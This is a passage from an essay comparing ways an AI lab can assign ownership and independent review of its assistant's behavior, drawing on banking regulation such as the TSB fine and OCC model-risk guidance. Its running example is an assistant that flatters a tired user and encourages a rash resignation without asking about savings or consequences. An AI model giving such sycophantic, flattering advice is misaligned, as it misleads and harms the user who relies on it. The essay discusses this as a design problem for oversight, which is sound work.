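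Owners assigned by subject know more about their areas, and OpenAI divides its work on catastrophic risks similarly. The lead for money would notice that the assistant never asked about savings, the lead for mental health might notice an exhausted man making a large decision at night, and the lead for tone would notice the praise. But each could reasonably think the conversation belonged to another lead. The lab could appoint a lead for careers, but the next user may ask about leaving a husband or dropping out of college, and no list of subjects will be complete. The design works only if one person owns everything not on the list and settles disagreements between leads, such as when one wants the assistant to ask more questions and another wants it to ask fewer.

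Having an owner and an independent reviewer is closest to the EU code and to banking practice. Before a release, the reviewer could run a few hundred conversations about large personal decisions and measure how often the assistant asks about the consequences. But if the specification only tells the assistant to be encouraging, the resignation letter passes the review. The owner and the reviewer may also each be less careful because the other is there, as may have happened when hospitals sent the same alert to two clinicians. And a reviewer with authority only over catastrophic risks, as in the reviews that labs now describe publicly, could do nothing about the letter.

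For a lab whose assistant has hundreds of millions of users, the independent check looks worthwhile, because it is the only one of the three designs that requires someone with no stake in the launch to look at the result. The reviewer's authority has to extend to everyday advice, and the owner's job has to include everything nobody else has claimed. Subject experts can still have defined tasks. The Australian Department of Finance's *RMG 211*, guidance for government bodies, separates the owner of a risk from the owners of its controls and any further treatment. In the lab, the head of behavior could own the risk that the assistant pushes people into rash decisions, while a financial adviser owns the test for it and a researcher owns the fix.

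A small deployer may do better with one owner, because a head of customer service who reads the assistant's conversations every morning already sees most of what a separate reviewer would find.

A weakness of all three designs is that the lab will probably never hear how a decision turned out, such as whether the supervisor's furniture sold. Banks mostly don't have this problem, because a bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, and its validators can compare a model's predictions with what happened. An owner could ask volunteers a few months later how their decisions turned out, but that would be slow, and few people may answer.

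### Scapegoats and paperwork

Some people object that a named owner is mainly somebody to blame. British banking provides a test of this, because since 2016 regulators have been able to fine senior managers personally for failures in the areas assigned to them. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The only individual they fined was its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, who was fined £81,620 in 2023 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised the supplier doing the work.

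Abarca was fined for failing to get better evidence that the supplier was ready, which he had the power to do. He still looks in some ways like a scapegoat, since the decision to go ahead was not his alone. But the bank's own fine was nearly 600 times as large, so having a named manager did not spare the company a penalty. A lab could reasonably copy the British rule's limit, under which an owner answers only for the steps that someone with that job, budget and authority could have taken. By that standard, it would be unfair to blame a head of behavior who asked for a sycophancy test and was refused the staff to build it.

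A limit of this kind needs to be in writing before anything goes wrong. Afterward, managers may be inclined to blame the person who worked with the AI, as participants were in the experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues.

The other objection is that naming owners produces paperwork, and banking offers some evidence for this. According to a footnote in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency had to explain in 2025 that its guidance did not require small community banks to validate their models every year. Some banks, or their examiners, had probably been treating yearly validation as compulsory. Partly in response to complaints from the industry, the 2026 guidance calls for banks to match their effort to the risk.

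Less paperwork is not always better. JPMorgan's reviewers had correctly recorded what the trading unit still needed to fix, but the bank failed to make the unit fix it. A lab can check for the same weakness by looking at what has happened since it named an owner. If the head of behavior has never changed a training run, delayed a launch or reopened a complaint that another team had closed, that person probably has little influence in practice.
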